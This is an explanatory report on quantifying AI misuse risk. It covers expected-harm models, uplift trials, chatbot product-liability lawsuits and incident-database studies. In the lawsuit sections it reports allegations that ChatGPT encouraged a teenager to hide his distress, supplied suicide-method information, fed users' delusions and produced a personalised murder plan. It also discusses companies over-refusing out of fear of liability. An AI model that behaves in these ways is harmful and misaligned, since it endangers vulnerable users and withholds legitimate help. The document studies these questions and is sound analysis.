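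Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. For seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. Nine human experts worked on one scenario, and simulated experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities and were more certain of them, especially for the most capable models. This is a concern because the evidence about those models is thinnest.

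Benchmarks also become less useful once nearly every leading model passes them, because they can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, was one of the two benchmarks in the cyber study. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of it, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator.

### From a test score to billions of dollars

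In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues used the method to express different companies' limits on cyber capabilities in one unit, expected yearly harm. They used their own illustrative values in the model rather than asking experts, and they advise against basing release decisions on those values without independent checks.

They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided it among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. For these attacks, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 5,000 more with it, and $4 million of damage per successful attack.

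They took the chance of success from a test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in six runs out of ten, so they set the chance at 0.60:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure criminals' success directly, because it uses a simulated network in place of a real company's. They also multiplied the chances of success at each phase of an attack, using figures from the SaferAI cyber study, and got an overall chance of 0.084. At that rate, the same attacks would cost about $1.7 billion. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference between this estimate and the one based on the simulated network.

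The ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year for a model that anyone can use through a public service. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The choice between 0.60 and 0.084 therefore matters less to the total than to the ransomware figure. The lower value would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

The total leaves out the benefit of AI that helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, which makes it too high. It also leaves out any improvement AI makes to attacks that would have happened anyway, which makes it too low. In the model, there are 80 million phishing attempts a year without AI, with a 10% success rate, and AI adds 16 million attempts with a 12% success rate. At $10,000 per successful attempt, the added attempts cause $19 billion in harm. If the existing phishers also used AI and reached 12%, the added harm would be $35 billion.

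The estimate also depends on who can access the model. Anterola and colleagues double the total if the weights are public. They lower it to about $0.3 billion if the developer checks and monitors its customers, but only because they assume, without support from any audit, that these measures prevent more than 99% of the misuse by all but the most skilled attackers.

They defend the modest conclusion that public access to a model this capable would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, whichever end of the cybercrime estimate they start from. They propose a limit based on test results rather than dollars. Developers would have to strengthen their safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at least once in a fixed number of runs with a fixed computing budget. The budget matters because models get further with more computing power.

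They could not propose a working limit for biological misuse. They found no test that covers a whole attack from planning to harm, that several companies accept, and that current models have not yet mastered.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, come closer to direct evidence. Most published trials concern biology, where misuse could do the most harm and the fewest attacks have been recorded.

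The early studies are now mainly of historical interest. In a classroom exercise in 2023, chatbots gave non-scientists information with dangerous uses, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that the exercise had no control group. In 2024 OpenAI tested 100 people with and without GPT-4, and the research institute RAND compared attack plans that teams had written with and without a language model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that neither study found a statistically significant difference. This means that chance could explain any differences they observed, but small studies can miss a real effect.

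In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. Their study had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, while earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 could use only the internet. Both groups attempted the same five tasks, which served as proxies for the skills of working with viruses, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

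Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Because so few people finished, the trial was unlikely to settle whether AI helped. By a standard formula, it would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

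AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the stage. On growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. An analyst who wants one multiplier for an expected-harm model could defend any of several figures from this trial, and the choice would change the estimated harm severalfold.

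AI made a much clearer difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered just over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, which asked for long written answers.

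OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. Yet models of that generation gave novices no clear advantage in finishing the laboratory work. This contrast makes it hard to convert benchmark scores into probabilities of misuse.

One explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which people learn by practice and a chatbot can't supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Manual skill changes slowly, but advice can improve with every release, and they found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence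 about those on sale today, and only a new trial could show how much of the barrier remains.

The choice of participants also matters. People with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. Anterola and colleagues summarise Anthropic's trials with experts, in which those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a written task as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was below 2.

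Some developers now compare a new model with one that is already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices did a written task with either Beam, the new model, or Kimi K3, the existing one. Those with Beam scored lower. This helps assess whether releasing Beam adds to the existing risk, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and the answers weren't checked in a laboratory. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* also measures uplift against whatever is publicly available, but its examples are search engines, scientific literature and online forums. Two trials of the same model can therefore report different uplift if one control group has better tools.

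### Should the numbers set limits?

Murray and colleagues want developers and regulators to set limits on expected harm, much as aviation limits the rate of catastrophic failures. Company frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard has reduced the risk, or whether that is enough. Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significant" damage, which could fit almost any outcome. If analysts predict ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, they know they have to revise their risk model.

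One objection to these estimates is that a result in dollars looks like a measurement even when every factor behind it is an opinion, and the company that wants to release the model may be the one choosing the values. If the law set a limit of $500,000 of added harm in the fraud example, a developer could assume ten attempts per fraudster instead of 20 and pass with an estimate of $250,000. An average can also hide the worst cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where a few rare disasters cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

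Some researchers assess risk without estimating probabilities. Chin maps the steps from hazard to harm in a flowchart, which can show where a safeguard would interrupt them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate the probability of extinction and reject any single equation for the different routes to it. Their subject is more speculative than any misuse trial, but the probability of the rarest kinds of misuse is similarly hard to estimate.

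Supporters of numerical estimates reply that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesses, because a company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable whether or not it has written down a figure. A written figure also lets critics see exactly which input they dispute. Analysts who want to be less precise can use broad bands that span orders of magnitude, as Wisakanto and colleagues do in 2025 work that the SaferAI team discusses. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes another way to set thresholds, using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives.

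Analysts can also check experts' guesses against trial results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The SaferAI team hopes to register its own predictions before future cyber trials. After enough of these comparisons, analysts would know whose estimates deserve weight.

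This reply works better for some misuses than for others. Banks and police record frauds, and security firms see cyberattacks every day, so evidence will contradict a bad estimate within a year or two. For biological attacks, a trial can correct one input, such as how often novices complete a laboratory task, but nothing can test the estimated number of attackers or the final harm. A numerical limit there would rest on judgement as long as the attacks it is meant to prevent do not happen.

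Even in cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. For now, the numbers are more useful for choosing safeguards than for passing or failing a model, because a choice between safeguards can be right even if the numbers are far off. Suppose a filter would remove a third of the added harm in the fraud example and cost $50,000 a year. At the lowest estimate in the table, $250,000, it would prevent about $83,000 of losses, so it is worth buying whichever estimate is right.

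## Chatbots and the misuse defence in court, 2024 to 2026

Developers estimate the risk of misuse before they release a model, while courts judge it after someone has been injured or killed. In these cases, the user has often broken the supplier's terms of use. Since 2024, families and state governments in the United States have sued chatbot companies over suicides, delusions and killings. OpenAI has argued in one case that the user's own misuse caused his death. Under American law, misuse that a supplier could have foreseen rarely excuses the supplier completely, but it can reduce the damages the supplier has to pay.

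### How American law treats misuse

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law and varies by state. An injured person usually claims that the design was defective, that the supplier failed to warn, or both. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which opened the best-known chatbot case, sets out California's two tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product falls short of the safety that ordinary consumers expect, in foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The duty to warn covers dangers the supplier knew about or could have known about from the science of the time.

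California's standard jury instructions make misuse a complete defence only if the supplier proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee and was the sole cause of the harm. Suppliers are therefore responsible for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, much as they are under Guide 51.

Foreseeable misuse can still reduce damages through comparative fault, in which a jury gives each party a share of the blame. If a jury sets damages at $10 million and puts 60% of the fault on the injured user, the supplier would pay $4 million in California. Under a 2023 Florida law, a plaintiff who bears more than half the fault generally gets nothing. In the Benavides case against Tesla, the driver was at fault, but the victims avoided this problem because they bore no blame themselves.

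A supplier can also argue that somebody else's crime broke the chain of causation, but this usually fails if the crime was foreseeable. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not liable when a customer uses it in a robbery, but a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries may be liable for the next one. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which similarly breaks the chain, though many make an exception when the defendant's conduct brought on the mental condition that led to it.

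Terms of use give suppliers limited protection against product liability claims. According to the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, a disclaimer does not bar a claim for personal injury caused by a new product. A breach of the terms may still help to show that the user was at fault. If a chatbot is legally a service, however, the plaintiff generally has to prove negligence, and the supplier can rely more on its contract.

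### The test in the EU

Under the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". According to a recital, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children.

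| | California | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | Supplier remains liable, but may pay less | Part of foreseeable use, unless unreasonable in the circumstances |
| Injured person's own fault | Reduces compensation | Can reduce it or rule it out |
| Third party's act | Can end liability if unforeseeable | Does not reduce liability if a defect also caused the damage |
| Warnings | Can meet the duty to warn | Cannot by themselves make a defective product safe |
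| Terms excluding liability for injury | Generally no effect on product claims | No effect |

The row on third parties could matter a great deal for chatbots. In Europe, a supplier whose defective product helped cause a killing could not reduce its liability by blaming the killer, although the victim's family would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the death.

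Products that reach the market or enter service by 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which also refers to the use people could reasonably expect but does not mention software.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major American test concerned Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his conversations with the app's characters had led to his death.

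The company replied that its chatbot was a service, and that the chatbot's output was speech users had a First Amendment right to receive. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features. She let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

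The ruling separates a chatbot's design from the ideas it expresses, though the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. A single cruel sentence looks more like expression, but it may also result from a design choice if the developer trained the model to agree with whatever users say.

The judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Other courts do not have to follow her ruling. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could consider whether the design was defective or had caused the death. In October the company filed for bankruptcy, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026).

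### What the Raines allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam, 16, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide, encouraged him to hide his distress from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

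The Raines say that Adam was using the model, GPT-4o, in a reasonably foreseeable way. They blame features that they say OpenAI designed to foster dependence, including memory of personal details, human-like empathy and flattering replies. By their account, he was eventually exchanging more than 650 messages a day with the model.

The complaint also describes safeguards that OpenAI had but allegedly did not use. Its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted books, and the Raines argue that OpenAI could have built a similar block for conversations about suicide.

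The comparison with copyright is weaker than it looks. A reader who can't get a free copy of a book loses little, but a person in distress may be worse off if the chatbot stops replying and they have no one else to talk to. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team had told the *New York Times* that the company trained ChatGPT to continue such conversations and point to helplines, because users find a sudden stop jarring. A better alternative design for the Raines' case is a chatbot that keeps talking, refuses to discuss suicide methods and notifies a parent or another person.

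The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI first tested GPT-4o with single questions, and that it scored 100% on refusing instructions for self-harm. They allege that it scored only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. The later test may also have contained harder questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. But long conversations were an ordinary and foreseeable way to use ChatGPT, and a safety analysis should have included them.

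### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company argued that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

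In its answer, OpenAI also blames any harm on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Futurism. OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, reports that the company also relied on a term making use of the service "at your sole risk". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Gizmodo.

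OpenAI's best argument is about causation. If Adam had been suicidal for years and ignored 100 suggestions to get help, a jury could doubt that a different chatbot would have saved him. Tesla made a similar argument, that drivers drop their phones in every make of car. However, the suggestions also indicate that ChatGPT had detected the danger many times. Adam could ignore them, much as George McGee learned to clear the alerts in his Tesla.

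The argument that his use was unforeseeable looks much weaker. OpenAI had built a system to detect messages about self-harm, and few companies would do that for something they did not expect. The policy alone proves little, because a company may ban an act it considers unlikely. Lawyers often list every available defence in their answer to a complaint, so OpenAI may not argue this one at trial.

Misuse is more likely to affect the division of fault, but a California jury would judge Adam's conduct by the care expected of a child of his age and experience. Minors in the state can also generally cancel contracts, which weakens any argument based on the terms he accepted.

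No trial date appears to have been set. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' breakdown of the eight cases in the original request. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Only two of the eight involved minors, so most of the plaintiffs cannot rely on the special rules for children.

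### What OpenAI could have known

Plaintiffs argue that distress, emotional dependence and use by teenagers were known patterns. A survey cited by the Los Angeles Times (2025) found that about 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The newspaper also reports that 45 state attorneys general had written to 12 AI companies about harm to children.

What OpenAI should have foreseen depends on what it could have known at the time. The attorneys general sent their letter in August 2025, four months after Adam Raine died, so it is more useful to later plaintiffs than to his parents. The Garcia suit was public six months before his death, but it concerned another company's product.

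OpenAI can answer that it has kept improving its safeguards. After the Raines sued, it promised stronger protection in long conversations (Fortune, 2025), and it introduced parental controls in September 2025. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts come out in court. It also said it had more than 900 million weekly users. With so many users, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does, so a plaintiff has to show that the design contributed to a particular death.

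California allows juries in strict liability cases to hear about a supplier's later improvements, so the Raines could use the new tests as evidence that better ones had been feasible. Many other courts do not allow such evidence to be used to prove a defect. The usual reason is that suppliers might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer.

A newer case would test the causation defence differently. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several plaintiffs, describes Mathias Habib as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If a jury accepts that he had no such history, OpenAI could not point to an earlier illness, but it could still dispute what the conversations show or argue that something else caused his death.

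### Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. It alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made minors dependent on it. It also alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, although tens of thousands of its users in Florida were under 13.

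Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

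The misuse defence is less useful against claims of deception, because these concern what the company said about its product. A state can argue that parents were misled about the risks whether or not their children obeyed the terms. A company's marketing can also undermine its claim that the product was intended only for narrow uses. Florida quotes advertisements promoting ChatGPT for health advice, farming and car repair, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Misuse matters more to the public nuisance claim, which depends on the harm that ChatGPT caused.

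Clear warnings can help OpenAI defend itself against a claim that it misled people. In a Georgia defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a judge ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the user, a journalist, that its output could be wrong. Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements gave no such warning. A person who believes a chatbot understands them may also pay less attention to a warning than the journalist did.

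*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied to the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system is perfect. The company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. In October, Common Sense Media, a child safety organisation, rated that version an "unacceptable risk". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Common Sense Media found that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

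Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values, which goes well beyond the usual remedies for misleading advertising. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit to guide other plaintiffs and lawmakers, whether or not the state wins.

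### When the user harms somebody else

Some plaintiffs are victims of ChatGPT users, or the victims' families. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT supported his delusions, and its suit is one of the 12 coordinated cases. OpenAI has failed to halt a separate suit involving Soelberg's own estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

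Two victims can have different legal positions even when one conversation led to both deaths. A jury could reduce the compensation for Soelberg's death because of his own acts, but it would have no such reason to reduce it for his mother's. The terms he accepted also do not bind her estate. However, her estate has to overcome the argument that his crime broke the chain of causation.

That argument is stronger when the user already has a crime in mind before turning to the chatbot. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI answers that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

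American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from another person's crime. One exception is in California, where a therapist may have to act when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable victim. A plaintiff could argue that a chatbot resembles a therapist when it discusses a user's intentions. OpenAI could reply that it has no professional relationship with its users and that nobody reads most of their conversations.

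Plaintiffs have a stronger case if the chatbot helped create the motive. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a personalised plan for killing him. If that is true, OpenAI could not easily claim that her intention arose entirely outside its product. The plan is also easier to connect to the crime than general information she could have found in a library.

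### Speech and useful help

Broad liability could suppress lawful speech as well as dangerous replies. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, argues that text from an AI system is still speech. Defendants can also cite a 1991 case in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher because product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. Books may also lawfully explain the history of poisons or discuss a novel about suicide, as a chatbot might.

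Developers may also respond to lawsuits by refusing too much. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations about suicide involves someone in immediate danger (the figure is invented). A company that ended every conversation about suicide would cut off 999 other people for each person in danger. Some of those 999 might be grieving or trying to help a friend.

Supporters of liability can reply that California's second test already weighs a design's benefits against its risks, so a company can defend a feature that helps many people. They can also ask for narrower measures, such as refusing to explain methods. Unlike an encyclopedia, a chatbot adapts its replies to one reader over months and may detect that the reader is in danger. But fear of a large verdict could lead a company to refuse more requests than a court would require, because the people it turns away rarely sue.

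### Bills on liability for misuse

Congress has not settled these questions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

A bipartisan group of senators is seeking to make the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents. Including users would keep a deterrent for people who choose to cause harm.

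Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require chatbot companies to prevent and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable harms to minors". Companies would have to test for these harms and publish the results. They would then address part of the question of what harms are foreseeable during design rather than in court, as Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The group says no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children.

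A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It expressly lets them dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, so OpenAI can still plead misuse in California.

### What no court has decided

No American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot's design was defective, or whether a user's breach of the supplier's terms was foreseeable misuse. The California courts have not yet ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI describes it as a "software-based service". The status of its output under the First Amendment is also unsettled.

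Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from most claims over content that other people post. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but National Law Review still expected companies to raise it in the coordinated cases. The defence fits chatbots poorly because the model writes its own replies, though a company could try to argue that those replies derive from other people's text.

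Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that a safer design was available. An engineer can build a chair with wider legs and measure how often it tips, but a developer often cannot say which part of a language model's training produced a particular reply. An expert might have to retrain the model or change its safeguards, then run thousands of similar conversations to measure how often the dangerous reply recurred. The plaintiffs would need OpenAI's internal records for this, and probably access to the old model. The coordinated cases may show how much of this a court will order the company to provide.

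## What recorded incidents show about anticipating misuse

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, so they can be used to ask whether the people who analyse AI systems expect the misuse that later happens. The records are good enough to show which kinds of misuse journalists report, but they are much weaker evidence of what anybody had predicted.

### Coding 9,001 incidents

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, both compiled by editors, supplied 2,872 incidents. The other 6,129 came from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports. The researchers removed OECD reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. They merged duplicates and counted a continuing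 episode, including any later lawsuits, as one incident.

Claude Opus 5.5 coded each incident by reading its record and the articles it cited, choosing one of 24 types of risk, and quoting the words that supported each label. Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of the incidents. On a sample of 100, Opus and a human coder reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two language models reached 0.88 to 0.90 with each other on the type of risk. This is strong agreement about what the records contain, but it doesn't show that the news stories were accurate.

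The coders put 3,828 incidents (43%) under "malicious actors and misuse", which covers fraud, targeted manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation and surveillance.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that companies describe to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They matched 1,901 incidents to companies with filings from before and after the incident. Malicious actors and misuse account for only 8% of these incidents.

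The drop is weak evidence of how common misuse is. To match an incident, the researchers needed to know who had supplied or used the AI system, and the records identify neither for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents. Even if a copy of a scammer's fake video survives, it usually doesn't show which program made it, whereas a car's maker is easy to identify after a crash. Most of the other 2,122 incidents drop out because the supplier or user does not file with the SEC, as with a private company such as OpenAI, a public body or the fraudster. As a result, failures and limitations of AI systems rise from 13% of all incidents to 30% of the matched ones. An analyst who studied only incidents with a known, listed supplier would badly underestimate misuse.

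### A label for misuse, but no total

The codebook has a separate label for misuse as product safety engineers use the word, so the 43% is not a count of it. The coder writes the system's intended purpose in one clause, then decides whether the use that led to the harm was within that purpose, was misuse, or is unclear. If it was misuse, the coder also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible.

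The two classifications overlap only partly. Using an app sold for making fake nude pictures of real people would probably count as within purpose, because its maker intended that use, but the incident belongs under malicious actors. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly lists "harm by design" separately from "AI misuse". Conversely, a driver who reads a phone while Autopilot steers is misusing the car, but a coder would probably put a resulting crash under overreliance or system failure.

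Allmendinger and colleagues take their definitions from the EU AI Act but tell coders not to judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question. This is sensible, since the answer depends on what the supplier knew before the harm, which news reports rarely cover.

The paper gives no totals for the label and no separate score for how reliably the coders applied it. It comes closest to a result in remarking that in most fraud incidents a user or a third party had misused the system. The published dataset includes the label for every incident, so other researchers can count the cases, but they would have to find out separately which ones the suppliers could have predicted.

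### What developers and companies wrote beforehand

Model cards, where developers describe their models and the models' risks, are one place to look for earlier predictions. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They used GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into seven groups, then compared the results with 967 risks from research frameworks and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

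| Type of risk | Share of risks named by developers | Share of risks named by researchers | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both neglect malicious use. The figures support this much better for developers than for researchers, whose 17% is not far below 22%. Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limits, such as texts too long for the model to process. Their descriptions of misuse were often vague. One card for a video generator lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to a romance scam, a political fake or something harmless.

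These percentages measure attention, and a developer can name a risk without giving it much space. If a card lists nine technical faults and one kind of fraud, fraud makes up only 10% of the list, but the developer has still predicted it. Rao and colleagues also didn't check whether a model's card had named the misuse that later involved that model.

Most models can't be checked this way, because only 9,668 of the model cards, about 2%, contained any real information about risks. Many developers had left that part of the template blank. Popular models do somewhat better. *RiskRAG* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which 39 of the 100 most downloaded models had a section on risks, compared with 17% of all cards.

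Securities filings allow a closer comparison, because they are dated and come from named companies. In 45% of the 1,901 matched incidents, at least one company involved had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began. In 42% of the fraud incidents, no company involved disclosed the risk of fraud before the incident or in its next filing. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the victims bear most of the loss, so the company has little to report to investors. A safety team might still have foreseen the fraud and described it in an internal document.

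Companies seem to have learned more from general publicity than from their own experience. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new type of risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Almost all of the 972 (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. At the end of 2022, one company in the sample disclosed the risk that AI would help with cyberattacks or weapons, and by the third quarter of 2026, 45% did.

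### Misuse that companies detect themselves

AI companies know about misuse that no newspaper has covered, because they can review flagged conversations and close accounts. Their reports can fill some gaps in the databases, as they did for the second *International AI Safety Report*.

A company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, and it decides which cases to publish. It usually can't tell whether a fraudster later succeeded with another model, and it can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Counts of closed accounts are also hard to interpret. If a company closes 100 accounts for fraud one year and 200 the next, fraud may have doubled or the company may have hired more reviewers. To tell which, a reader would need to know how many accounts the company checked and how it chose them.

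Formal filings add very little. The companies involved reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents themselves, according to Allmendinger and colleagues.

### Tools that propose scenarios

If developers overlook misuse because they think first about how a model fails, software could prompt them to consider how people might use the model. Several research groups have built tools for this, using language models, past incidents or both. These tools serve the same purpose as the guidewords car engineers use.

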